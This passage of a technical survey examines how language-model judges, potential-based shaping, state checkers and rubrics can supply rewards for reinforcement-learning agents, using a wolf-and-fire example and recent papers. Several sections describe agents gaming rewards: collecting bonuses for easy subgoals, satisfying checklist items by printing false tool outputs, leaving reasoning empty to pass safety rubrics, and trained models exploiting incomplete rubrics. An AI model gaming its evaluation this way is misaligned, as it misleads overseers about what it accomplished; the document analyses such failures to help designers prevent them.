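[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

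The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over an episode of T steps, the sum telescopes in this way to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential at the end of every episode to zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions. Every policy's expected total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best even if the judge's scores are wrong.

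Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, give a version of this theorem for episodes of limited length that explicitly requires the potential to be zero at the end. They also prove that a plain bonus for an action can change which policy is best. In their example, a program decides when a language-model agent should check, revise or submit its work. If the program receives a bonus for each check it orders, it may order unnecessary checks.

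In the wolf-and-fire example, suppose the potential is 0.1 at dusk, 0.9 when the wolf is dead and 0.3 when the fire is well fed, with γ set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Kill the wolf | Feed the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward after the job | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Extra reward at dawn | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |
| Sum of extra rewards | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average environment reward | 0.2 | 0.8 |
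| Total | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The wolf's advantage with the judge cancels, and the fire wins by 0.6, as it would without a judge. Three dead wolves don't change this, because if they raise the potential to 2.7, the agent loses 2.7 at dawn. The designer doesn't have to find the right weight either, because multiplying all the potentials by a hundred would leave the two sums equal.

If the designer forgot to set the final potential to zero, an agent that killed the wolf and froze would end the night in a state that the judge might still score at 0.9. The agent would keep that 0.9, which would bring back the skew.

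The method also requires the judge to score lasting conditions, such as "the wolf is dead and the fire is low". Motif's judge scored messages, which appear only briefly. With those scores as potentials, the agent would gain 0.9 when the message about the kill appeared and lose about as much on the next step, when it vanished. This would remove the skew, but also most of the guidance. Storing the judge's score for each state and reusing it is also wise, since a second query might return a different number, and the two would not cancel.

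### A guarantee that breaks when the subgoal changes

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply the theorem to language models. In their design, a model writes a plan as a list of subgoals. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score times a positive constant c, and the extra reward is

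F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

with the same subgoal in both terms. According to their Proposition 4.1, the best policy remains the best under any bounded potential and essentially any rule for switching subgoals.

As long as the subgoal stays the same, the sum telescopes as before. But suppose that the agent completes a subgoal on arriving in state s_k, and the program moves on to the next one. The step into s_k adds a term with Φ(s_k, old subgoal), and the step out of it subtracts a term with Φ(s_k, new subgoal). These are different numbers, so they don't cancel. Each change of subgoal leaves behind

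γᵏ × [Φ(s_k, old subgoal) − Φ(s_k, new subgoal)]

An accurate judge will score the old subgoal near 1, because the agent has just completed it, and will usually score the new one near 0. The agent therefore keeps a bonus of about c, slightly discounted, for each completed subgoal. That bonus depends on what the agent does, so the proposition is false as stated. The error in the proof is the claim that the rule for switching subgoals doesn't affect the argument.

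The error can change which policy is best. Suppose the plan is "kill the wolf, then feed the fire", c and γ are both 1, and the agent has time for only one task. Killing the wolf raises the score for the current subgoal from 0 to 1, which earns a bonus of 1. The agent keeps this bonus after the subgoal changes. Including the average environment reward, killing the wolf is worth 1.2 and feeding the fire only 0.8.

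This matters because the subgoals come from a language model whose plans covered only 55% of the steps in hand-written plans, so the agent may earn bonuses for following a faulty plan. The program also requests a new plan at regular intervals, so an agent could keep collecting bonuses for easy new subgoals, the same problem as in the three wolves example.

The remedy is to use the new subgoal g′ in the first term:

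F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

Every number then appears twice again, once added and once subtracted. In the example, killing the wolf earns nothing extra, and the fire wins by 0.8 to 0.2. But the potential drops from nearly c to about 0 whenever the agent completes a subgoal, so success looks like a loss at that moment. The designer can avoid this by adding c to the potential for every subgoal already completed. The sum still telescopes if the potential is zero at the end.

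Hounwanou and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed the problem. They checked the proposition in an environment with three states and no change of subgoal. In their Minigrid trial, they switched off the extra reward because scoring every state with a language model on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks. The agent never advanced to a second subgoal anyway, because the wording of the plans didn't match the phrases the program used to detect completion.

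Their numerical check also seems not to set the final state's potential to zero. In one test, every state has a potential of 1, and the best policy is worth 0.90 before the extra reward. With a final potential of zero, the extra reward should lower this value by 1, to −0.10. They report 0.71, which is 0.90 − 1 + 0.81, so the final state kept its potential of 1.

The best policy stayed the best in all four of their tests, but it wouldn't always. If the final state had a potential of −2, finishing would be worth −0.72 and circling between the other two states would be worth −0.47, before subtracting the same starting potential from both. The agent would then do best by never finishing. Neither error affects the original theorem, and both are easy to fix.

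### What the guarantee leaves open

Even a correct version guarantees only that the best policy doesn't change, not that the agent will find it soon. In the wolf-and-fire example, the agent earns 0.8 right after killing the wolf and 0.2 right after feeding the fire, and the difference cancels out only at dawn. Until the agent learns about this later correction, killing the wolf looks better. It learns this quickly with one night per episode, but in NetHack the correction may come thousands of steps later. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

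How serious this is in practice remains unclear. Hounwanou and colleagues trained no agent with a model-scored potential, and Yi and Song rewarded only the final result. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn argued that their language rewards could take a potential-based form, but the guarantee probably doesn't cover the rewards they used. They limited those rewards to between 0 and 1, and rewards that are never negative can't cancel what the agent has already earned. Their failed runs therefore may not be evidence of slow learning.

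Potential-based shaping can make an agent learn faster from an environment reward, but it cannot replace that reward, because the guarantee removes the judge's influence over which policy is best. If the environment never gives a reward, every policy has the same total, −Φ(s₀), so none is better than another. With this shaping, Motif's agents that learned from the judge alone would have had nothing to maximize.

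This is a loss when the environment reward is flawed. The NetHack score gives the player points for killing its own pet and none for monsters the pet kills. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time, while agents trained on the judge's rewards did so about 33% of the time, though with large differences between runs. If the judge's scores were used as a potential, the low scores for harming pets would cancel out along with the high scores for newts. Hallucinating the Oracle would likewise still earn whatever reward the faulty task gives it.

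A weighted sum keeps both the useful information in the judge's scores and their skew, while a potential removes both. The choice depends on which reward the designer trusts more. If the environment reward measures the goal well but is rare, a potential is safer. If the environment reward misses much of what matters, the designer should try to repair it first, as Klissarov and colleagues did with the Oracle task.

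### Building a reward where none exists

An agent that edits a spreadsheet or files an email usually gets no reward from the software. A designer can create one by writing a program that inspects the result. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for 33 desktop applications and 1,000 tasks, using language models to write most of the code.

The checkers open saved files, query the databases where applications keep their settings, or read the state of a running browser. They don't look at the screen or read the agent's account of its work. Each task has about seven such checks on average, and the reward is the fraction that pass. If an agent says it saved an invoice but didn't, the check for that invoice fails.

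Wei and colleagues compared the checkers with a language-model judge on 120 completed tasks that people had also assessed. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to pick out the relevant steps, then inspected the screenshots and could request more. It agreed with the human verdict on 95 tasks, and the checkers agreed on 113. The judge tended to miss errors that look small on screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells.

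Before Wei and colleagues corrected the checkers, they agreed with people about 85% of the time, not far above the judge's 79%. To find errors, the team ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and looked for disagreements between the checkers and a language model that reviewed the same runs. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checker was at fault in 76 of these. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76, and agreement with people rose to about 94%.

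The language model was therefore useful for finding faults even though it was the weaker judge. However, if the checker and the model both accept the same kind of faulty work, this procedure can't catch the error. The error then stays in the reward, and an agent may well find it during training.

Rewarding an agent for the fraction of checks passed creates a further risk, because it rewards unfinished work. GPT-5.4 fully completed 68.3% of the tasks but received an average reward of 88.4%. These partial rewards measure progress correctly, but they resemble the rewards for near misses that did so much damage in Montezuma's Revenge. If a check already passes before the agent has done anything, the agent would even be rewarded for doing nothing. Giving a reward only when every check passes avoids this, but the reward then becomes rarer and the agent has less to learn from.

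A potential fits well here because the judge's scores can then guide the agent without changing which behavior is best, while the checkers reward it for completing the task. Wei and colleagues offer their checkers for training but only evaluate existing agents in their experiments, so nobody yet knows how well this combination would work on their tasks.

Checkers also cover only what someone thought to check and could express in code. A program that inspects only the final state won't detect that the agent archived an email and then restored it. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks from their collection because at least one requirement depended on how the result looked. For instance, a program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to determine whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes. They used a language-model judge for such requirements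 instead.

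## Making the judge list what the description leaves out

If no state checker exists, the designer can have a language model list in plain words what success requires, then have the judge look for evidence that the agent met each requirement. Events that aren't part of any requirement earn no reward, however dramatic.

The obvious weakness is that a language model writes the list, and it learned what success requires from texts that leave routine steps out.

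### From a task to a list of conditions

The procedure has four steps:

1. A model reads the task and writes down the conditions for success without seeing any trajectory.
2. The designer freezes the list, so that every trajectory faces the same conditions.
3. The judge searches the trajectory for evidence of each condition.
4. A fixed rule turns the results into a model score.

In the wolf-and-fire example, the model might list four conditions for surviving the night: the fire is alight, there is enough wood, the agent has eaten, and the shelter is closed. Suppose the agent that kills the wolf eats some of it but meets none of the other conditions. The agent that tends the fire also stores wood and closes the shelter but goes to bed hungry, so it meets three. Averaging over the four conditions gives 0.25 for killing the wolf and 0.75 for tending the fire, whereas the judge's direct scores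 were 0.9 and 0.3. Killing three wolves would still earn only 0.25, because the agent can meet the food condition only once.

The judge has to write its list of conditions before it receives a trajectory, because otherwise it may fit the conditions to the behavior. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of its judge wrote and scored the list in a single call, and that this version wrote lenient criteria tailored to what the agent could satisfy.

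The fixed rule guards against a different lapse, in which the judge notices that something is missing but disregards it. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave judges correct lists of requirements written by people and asked them to choose between two answers. In one case the judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code that the list required, but still chose that answer for its better explanation.

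### Averaging and gating

The simplest fixed rule is to average the conditions, but then meeting easy conditions can make up for failing an essential one. Suppose the model adds four conditions about predators: the wolf is dead, a weapon is at hand, the tracks lead away, and the camp has a lookout. If the hunter meets all four and the fire-tender meets none, the hunter now has five of eight conditions and the fire-tender has three.

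A gate prevents this by making later credit depend on a prerequisite, such as collecting the key that the agent left behind in Montezuma's Revenge. The table shows the scores under several rules.

| Rule | Wolf day | Fire day |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four original conditions | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average of all eight conditions | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Average of all eight, but 0 unless the fire is alight | 0 | 0.38 |
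| 1 if all four original conditions hold, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the original four, but 0 unless the wolf is dead | 0.25 | 0 |

The last two rows show the risks of gating. A gate that requires everything gives both days the same score, so the agent learns nothing from the difference between them. A gate on the wrong condition restores the skew and makes it stronger than it would be with averaging.

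The most careful comparison of the two rules comes from a study of written medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on a weighted sum of criteria. The model's score on criteria of the same type rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

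In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming an additional item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. This resembles the salience skew, since the summed reward depends much more on what an answer mentions than on what it lacks.

The physicians' score rose back to 34.9 when the same criteria, word for word, were grouped so that each group counted only if all its criteria were met. The gate works by changing how much meeting one criterion adds to the score. If an agent meets each of the other two criteria in a group of three half the time, independently, learning to meet the third adds only a quarter of the group's value. It adds the full value once the agent reliably meets the other two.

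But strict gating was not essential. Partial credit for each group gave 36.3, and having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score gave 36.7. The improvement seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. None of these rules brought the score back to that of the untrained model, partly because the reward still added up the group scores and the model could increase it by writing more.

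Gates for agents can be very simple. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, applies its list only if the agent finishes within its token limit. Otherwise the agent receives −0.5, however well it started.

### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues released their judge, the Universal Verifier, in April 2026. It assesses agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as finding a product or booking a table, and its design follows four principles.

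The criteria must be specific and must not overlap. Early lists included requirements that were not part of the task, which the team calls phantom criteria. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and then find songs by its performers on Spotify. The old list also required ticket information and links to both sites, so an agent that had done the task got 5 points out of 9 and failed. Without those requirements, the agent got 5 out of 6 and passed.

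The verifier also reports process and outcome separately. The process score is the share of points on the list that the agent earned. The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

This depends on the third principle, which separates failures the agent could control from those it couldn't. The process score doesn't penalize an agent because an item is out of stock, but it does penalize giving up after one attempt. It also penalizes each mistake only once. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth.

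That is the opposite of gating. It suits a process score, which should show where the agent went wrong, but rewarding only process would give most of the credit to an attempt whose answer is useless. Under the separate outcome verdict, an attempt that lacks an essential part does not count as a success.

The fourth principle concerns evidence. The verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, then examines the few most relevant to each. It scores the criteria once from the agent's text alone and again with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. It also checks separately for side effects, because a list written in advance can't cover everything an agent shouldn't do. For example, one agent only had to compare shipping costs for a car part but put the part in the shopping cart. Verifying a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria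 takes 65 model calls.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on two sets of human-labeled trajectories. They measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 140 trajectories labeled in-house, the verifier's outcome verdicts reached a κ of 0.64. It accepted 1% of failures, compared with 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge. On 106 trajectories labeled by outside annotators, it accepted 8% of failures, compared with 60% for WebVoyager and 40% for WebJudge. The verifier also rejected about a third of the successes in each set.

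The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other is weaker than it looks, because it rests on labels that outside annotators finalized after seeing the verifier's verdicts and reasons. Before they saw these, the verifier's κ with the annotators was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators, and it rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful. Of the 34 outcome judgments that annotators later changed, 31 went from success to failure. One annotator described real mistakes that the verifier had pointed out, but some of the others may have deferred to it. The finding that the verifier rarely accepts failed runs is better supported, since the rate was 5% even against the earlier labels.

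Comparing judges that use the same underlying model can show how much of the improvement comes from the design. These figures are for outcome verdicts on the in-house set, which the team also used to develop the verifier.

| Judge | Underlying model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
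| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its architecture. This holds for overall agreement, because even with GPT-4o the verifier has a higher κ than any version of the other two. But most of the fall in accepted failures comes from the stronger model. Switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 cuts the share of failures it accepts from 45% to 10%, while the verifier with GPT-4o still accepts 36%.

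It is harder to establish how much of the gain came from the criteria. Rosset and colleagues estimate from their development history that better criteria brought about half of the gain in κ, but they call this evidence anecdotal. They didn't test the verifier without a list, though they did have weaker models score using lists written by GPT-5.2. With GPT-4o as the scorer, accepted failures barely changed, from 36% to 34%. With o4-mini, they fell from 15% to 7%, a difference of about five trajectories. A good list may therefore help only if the judge can apply it.

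### Tying each item to the task

Phantom criteria are hard to spot in a long list. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, August 2026) requires every checklist item to include a word-for-word quotation from the task and state how someone could verify the item. Of these items, 82% point to an existing test in the task's official checking program, 15% could have such a test but don't yet, and 3% need a judgment.

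People write the general rules for items once. A language model then applies them to each task and its tests, without seeing a trajectory or a solution, and a program confirms that the quotations and the named tests exist. For 87 tasks this produced 713 items. A second model reads the log of the agent's run and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". It may count tool outputs and file contents as evidence, but not the agent's own claims. The score is

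number of "yes" / (number of "yes" + number of "no")

Qin and colleagues tested whether the checklist score separates runs that passed the official tests from runs that failed. A randomly chosen passing run scored higher than a randomly chosen failing run with probability 0.689, counting ties as half. When the same judge gave one overall score instead, the probability was 0.619. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.002 to 0.118, so the advantage is likely but not certain. Asking the same five general questions for every task gave only 0.613, so splitting the judgment into parts doesn't help by itself. On pairs of runs that people had compared, the checklist matched their preference 73% of the time, and the overall score matched it 61% of the time.

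A list can direct the judge's attention, but it can't add information to the record. On a benchmark of software repairs, the judge abstained on 42% of items, and in 58 of 74 pairs the successful and unsuccessful runs got the same score. This judge can't see a step that leaves no trace in the log, just as Motif's judge couldn't see a step without a caption.

How abstentions are handled matters a great deal if the score becomes a reward. If the log of the wolf hunt includes the meal but not the fire, the wood or the shelter, the judge answers "yes" once and abstains on the rest, and the hunter gets a perfect score. Qin and colleagues report the share of decided items separately, which would reveal this problem. Counting every abstention as "no" would prevent it, but would also penalize useful work that the log doesn't show.

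### Criteria written after watching the agent

A model that fixes its list of criteria in advance can't anticipate every way a long run can go wrong. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the judge draft criteria from the task and extend them after reading each of six attempts. The judge merges the proposals, scores all six attempts against the same list, and drops any criterion that every attempt satisfied. An attempt that passes p criteria and fails f receives a reward of (p − f)/(p + f). The judge also names the steps responsible for each verdict, and training concentrates the credit on those steps. A step that no criterion mentions gets the average quality of the others, so it isn't treated as bad for going unmentioned.

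An agent was trained on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which programs check whether the agent completed its task. The judge never saw the results. The table gives the share of tasks completed on the standard test set.

| Training reward | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 69.4% |
| Random rewards | 74.0% |
| Official checks | 80.0% |
| One fixed list for all tasks | 81.1% |
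| Criteria from observed attempts | 82.1% |
| Criteria from observed attempts, with credit for steps | 85.3% |

Watching the attempts added one point alone and more when combined with credit for steps. On a harder test set with unfamiliar apps, the full method beat the fixed list by only one point. The comparison doesn't show that criteria from attempts are better than a list written in advance for each task, because the fixed list was the same for every task. The fixed list's main defect was that the agent soon satisfied about 95% of it, which left little to learn.

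*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses new criteria for every step. Its agent answers questions by searching for several pieces of information in turn. A second model reads the question, the history and the latest action, writes three criteria, and scores the action on them. Training pushes the step scores of each run to add up to the real outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

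That constraint limits the salience skew in a way the criteria alone cannot. If the agent kills the wolf and freezes, the scores for the night should add up to about 0, so negative scores for other steps have to offset a high score for the kill. The judge can still credit the wrong steps within a run, but it can't easily give a failed run a high total score.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two facts, the agent gave the exact answer 42.8% of the time with adapted criteria, 39.8% when the second model scored steps without writing criteria, and 38.0% with three fixed criteria. The differences were smaller on another set of questions, so adapting the criteria seems to help, but by varying amounts.

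DRACO needs no ground truth, but it has no way to correct a biased judge. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked its criteria against human judgment. ARCO has one, but only for tasks where someone can check the answer. Qin and colleagues' list is the easiest of the three to inspect because each item has a source and stays the same as the agent learns.

### The list can have the same gaps

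If texts rarely mention that a winter camp needs a woodpile, a model may also leave the woodpile off its list. If it lists only the fire and the food, the hunter and the fire-tender meet one condition each, and the fire-tender's advantage disappears.

Such lists can be incomplete. Hounwanou and colleagues asked a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5 with 14 billion parameters, to plan 20 Minigrid tasks and compared the plans with subgoals that people had written. On average, a plan covered only 54.8% of the true subgoals and contained 5.3 subgoals that matched none of them.

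Both numbers make the plans look somewhat worse than they were. A program matched the subgoals by looking for shared words, so many of the extra ones were relevant but more detailed, such as "Turn left to face the wall". But the wording matters as much as the content when subgoals gate the reward. If reward had depended on completing the subgoals in order, the agent in the Minigrid trial would have received none, because the program never recognized a subgoal as complete.

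RubricBench gives stronger evidence, from newer models and 1,147 pairs of answers to written requests. Five methods of generating lists recovered 26% to 54% of the items that human experts had written, and 54% to 76% of the generated items matched none of the experts'. The missing items were often implicit. When a user asked for code to convert every database query from one language to another, the experts' list included a requirement to say that this is impossible. The model's list included particular software libraries instead, so using it to judge led to a preference for an answer that falsely claimed to convert every query.

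A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), warns that a model-written list may be worse than none. In the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, every judge did 2 to 19 percentage points better with its own list than without one. But experts' lists added another 22 to 28 points, which shows how much the models' lists lacked. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because the researchers picked difficult pairs, including ones in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident.

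Neither study shows that reporting bias causes the omissions. To test that, someone would have to check whether the omitted items are the ones that texts mention least.

Asking for more items helps little. Zhang and colleagues found that generating up to 32 lists for the same request hardly changed accuracy. When Tian and colleagues asked for nine criteria per step instead of three, the model mostly reworded the same three themes. Asking for specific kinds of detail may work better, as it did with Kamath and colleagues' captions. One could prompt the judge to list what must happen first, what must not happen, and what people usually leave unsaid, though none of these studies tried it.

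A better reply is to take items from a source other than the model's idea of the task. The environment's rules are the most reliable source when available. If the game's code lowers the agent's temperature every hour without a fire, a program can derive that condition from the code, even if no one has written about it. Qin and colleagues do something similar by drawing on official tests, though the list will be incomplete if the tests are. Their quotations can justify items already on the list but can't reveal missing ones.

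Past failures can also reveal what the description leaves out. When an agent freezes beside a dead wolf, the missing fire is hard to overlook. DRACO uses past attempts to find such omissions, and much of the effect of Wang and colleagues' list of common mistakes in reward code may have come from the same kind of evidence. This only works if someone or something recognizes the failure, and a lenient judge may not.

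The strongest evidence is for having people edit the list. In RubricBench, a judge that used two items drawn at random from an expert's list was right 75% of the time, compared with 58% when it used its own complete list. The generating method that recovered the most expert items also started from broad criteria chosen by people. Examples help when experts can't write a list for each task. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that showing a model the lists for similar tasks made its own lists more like those of experts.

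### Satisfying the items alone

Even a complete list describes success only indirectly, and an agent in training will look for the easiest way to satisfy it. If the judge checks at dusk whether the fire is lit, the agent can light a handful of twigs and let them burn out. Checking whether the fire is still burning at midnight is better, and checking whether the agent is alive at dawn is better still, but survival is the ground truth the list was meant to replace.

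Qin and colleagues advise against using their score as a training reward until someone has studied whether it stays reliable in that role. They point out that separate, precisely worded items give an agent many small targets, and that it could meet some of them by printing false tool outputs. RUBAS addresses a simpler shortcut. Its list checks the agent's reasoning for safety, so an agent could do well by writing no reasoning. To prevent this, RUBAS subtracts 0.6 when the reasoning is empty.

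Such gaming can succeed in two ways, which need different remedies. First, the judge can wrongly mark an item as met. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers and counting the items that only the training judge accepts. Second, the agent can meet every item on a list that leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trained model beat its untrained version when strong judges used the list, but lost to it when judges of the same class compared the answers without a list. The list had rewarded completeness more than it penalized wordiness and factual errors. A stronger judge can't correct this kind of failure if it uses the same list.

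## Asking the judge counterfactual and contrastive questions

A list of conditions lets the designer decide what the judge looks for. Another approach is to ask the judge to compare the behavior with an alternative. In the wolf-and-fire example, the judge gave the hunt 0.9 when it scored the hunt alone. It may answer differently if asked how much better off the agent is than if it had stayed in camp.

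### Three kinds of question

A contrastive question compares one behavior with another:

> Two agents began the evening in the same camp with the same supplies. Agent A killed a wolf. Agent B fed the fire. Which is more likely to be alive at dawn? Answer A, B or "no difference".

Motif also used a judge to compare events, but drew the pairs from unrelated moments of play. Pairs with a shared starting point are better, since the judge may otherwise prefer an event only because it happened in a safer situation.

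A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if the agent had waited or done something else:

> At dusk the agent went out and killed a wolf. Estimate its chance of surviving until dawn. Then estimate what its chance would have been if it had sat still all evening. Give both numbers.

The reward is the first number minus the second.

The last kind uses an ordinary scoring question, but the designer edits the caption:

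> How much did this event improve the agent's chance of surviving the night? Answer with a number from 0 to 1.

The designer asks this about two versions of one event, in separate queries so that the judge can't see what changed.

| Edit | One version | Other version | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama only | "You kill the wolf." | "With a savage blow you bring down the snarling wolf." | Same score |
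| Consequence only | "You add wood. The fire burns until dawn." | "You add wood. The fire goes out at midnight." | Much lower score |

If an edit that only makes a caption more dramatic raises its score, the judge is rewarding drama. If an edit that changes the consequences hardly changes the score, the judge gives little weight to consequences. Edited captions are mainly useful for testing the judge, but they can also be used to train a better one.

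### What subtracting a baseline changes

Suppose the judge scores an evening on which nothing happened at 0.1. Subtracting this shared baseline still leaves the wolf ahead, 0.8 to 0.2, just as subtracting a uniform offset did.

Now suppose the judge answers the counterfactual question correctly, and that an agent that sits still survives 25% of the time. The hunter survives 20% of the time, so it scores 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. The fire-tender survives 80% of the time, so it scores 0.80 − 0.25 = +0.55. The order is now right because the judge estimated survival instead of rating the action itself. Subtracting 0.25 doesn't affect the order, since this baseline is also the same for both agents.

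Subtraction does help when the agent acts many times in an episode. With the original scores, killing three wolves earned 2.7. Suppose instead that after each step the judge estimates the agent's chance of surviving if it does nothing more, and the reward is the change in this estimate. The estimate then works like a potential, so the rewards add up to its total change. The first kill lowers the chance from 25% to 20% and the next two leave it there, so the three kills earn −0.05 in total.

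This method requires good estimates. If the judge has learned from adventure stories that hunters survive 70% of the time and fire-tenders 40%, the differences are +0.45 and +0.15, and the hunt again scores higher. An error that affects every evening equally would cancel out, but salience skew doesn't, because it inflates the estimate for the hunt and not the one for sitting still.

### Where the idea comes from

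Researchers who trained teams of agents were already subtracting what would have happened anyway long before language models became judges. When a whole team shares one reward G, an agent that does nothing still gets the full reward if the others succeed. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied rewards that avoid this problem, including one now called the difference reward:

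difference reward = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, with a default action in place of this agent's)

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent actually did, so any change in the agent's action that raises its difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. Here too, subtraction leaves the agent's best action unchanged. It removes the effect of the teammates' behavior, which makes the agent's own contribution easier to learn.

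Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, used language models for the same purpose. The models compared consecutive states from one agent's viewpoint at a time, assuming that its teammates would act as well as possible. An agent that stayed still received a reward of zero. This is a crude baseline for inaction because waiting can be the right choice. In one of Lin's tasks, for example, a rescuer sometimes has to wait for a teammate to clear the rubble.

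Research on side effects also uses inaction as a baseline. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalized an agent for making situations unreachable that would have remained reachable if it had done nothing. Comparing with the starting state instead would have penalized the agent for changes it didn't cause.

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) added a baseline to rewards from vision-language models. They gave CLIP one sentence describing the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and another describing the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Their method, goal-baseline regularization, reduces the influence of anything in the image that doesn't help distinguish the two sentences. Unlike subtracting a constant,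 this can change which of two states scores higher. But if the goal sentence is itself dramatic, the drama is part of what distinguishes it from the baseline, so the drama still affects the reward.

### Imagining the alternative or running it

To answer a counterfactual question, a judge has to predict events that never happened, and these can quickly diverge from what did happen. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), the researchers made the action a web agent had chosen unavailable and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and only about half of the words on the two pages appeared on both.

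The separation was a problem for those researchers because they wanted two runs that differed in only one respect. For a designer who wants to know what the action contributed, it is part of the answer. But it also shows how much the judge has to predict, and those predictions rely on the same uneven knowledge that produced the skew.

If the environment is a simulator, the designer can run the alternative instead. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about reinforcement-learning agents in this way. Ready-made functions produce the alternative trajectory for questions such as "What if we set the voltage of pump 1 to 2.5?" When a user asks about a different control rule, a language model writes that rule as code. It sometimes writes the wrong rule, so its output needs checking.

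In the wolf-and-fire example, the designer could restart the simulator at dusk a thousand times, have the agent sit still, and count how often it survives. Doing this for every training step would take a lot of compute, but the designer could run the alternative for just a few hundred events and compare the results with the judge's estimates. If the judge overestimates survival mainly after kills, its skew also affects its counterfactual answers.

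### Comparisons can magnify irrelevant differences

Comparing two options helps a judge notice small differences, but some of those differences are irrelevant. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured this with chatbot answers. They told another model to rewrite the answer that a judge had ranked lower so that it sounded more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing any facts. The judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when it compared the two side by side, while its preference changed about 9% of the time when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

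The judges also rarely declared a tie, even when the answers followed all the formatting instructions equally well. They gave such answers equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

Part of this contrast may come from the scale, since a seven-point score can hide a judge's slight preference. But separate scores were stable and still reflected real faults. When one answer broke an instruction and also sounded assertive, judges that compared the answers often chose it, while separate scores favored the correct answer about as reliably as before.

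For agents, this suggests using plain captions of similar length in comparisons and checking whether the judge's separate scores agree with its choices. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to be consistent across the two formats in the last of three training stages. Without that stage, its agreement with human labels on one test fell from 76.8% to 74.5%. The benefit is modest, and consistency alone can't remove a skew. A judge could consistently favor the wolf over the fire by scoring them 0.9 and 0.3 and also picking the wolf in a comparison.

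### Testing judges with edited text

Nearly all measurements of how edits change a judge's verdict come from written answers to users' requests, not from agents. They are still informative because a caption, like those answers, is a short text. They also show how hard it is to change only one feature of a text at a time.

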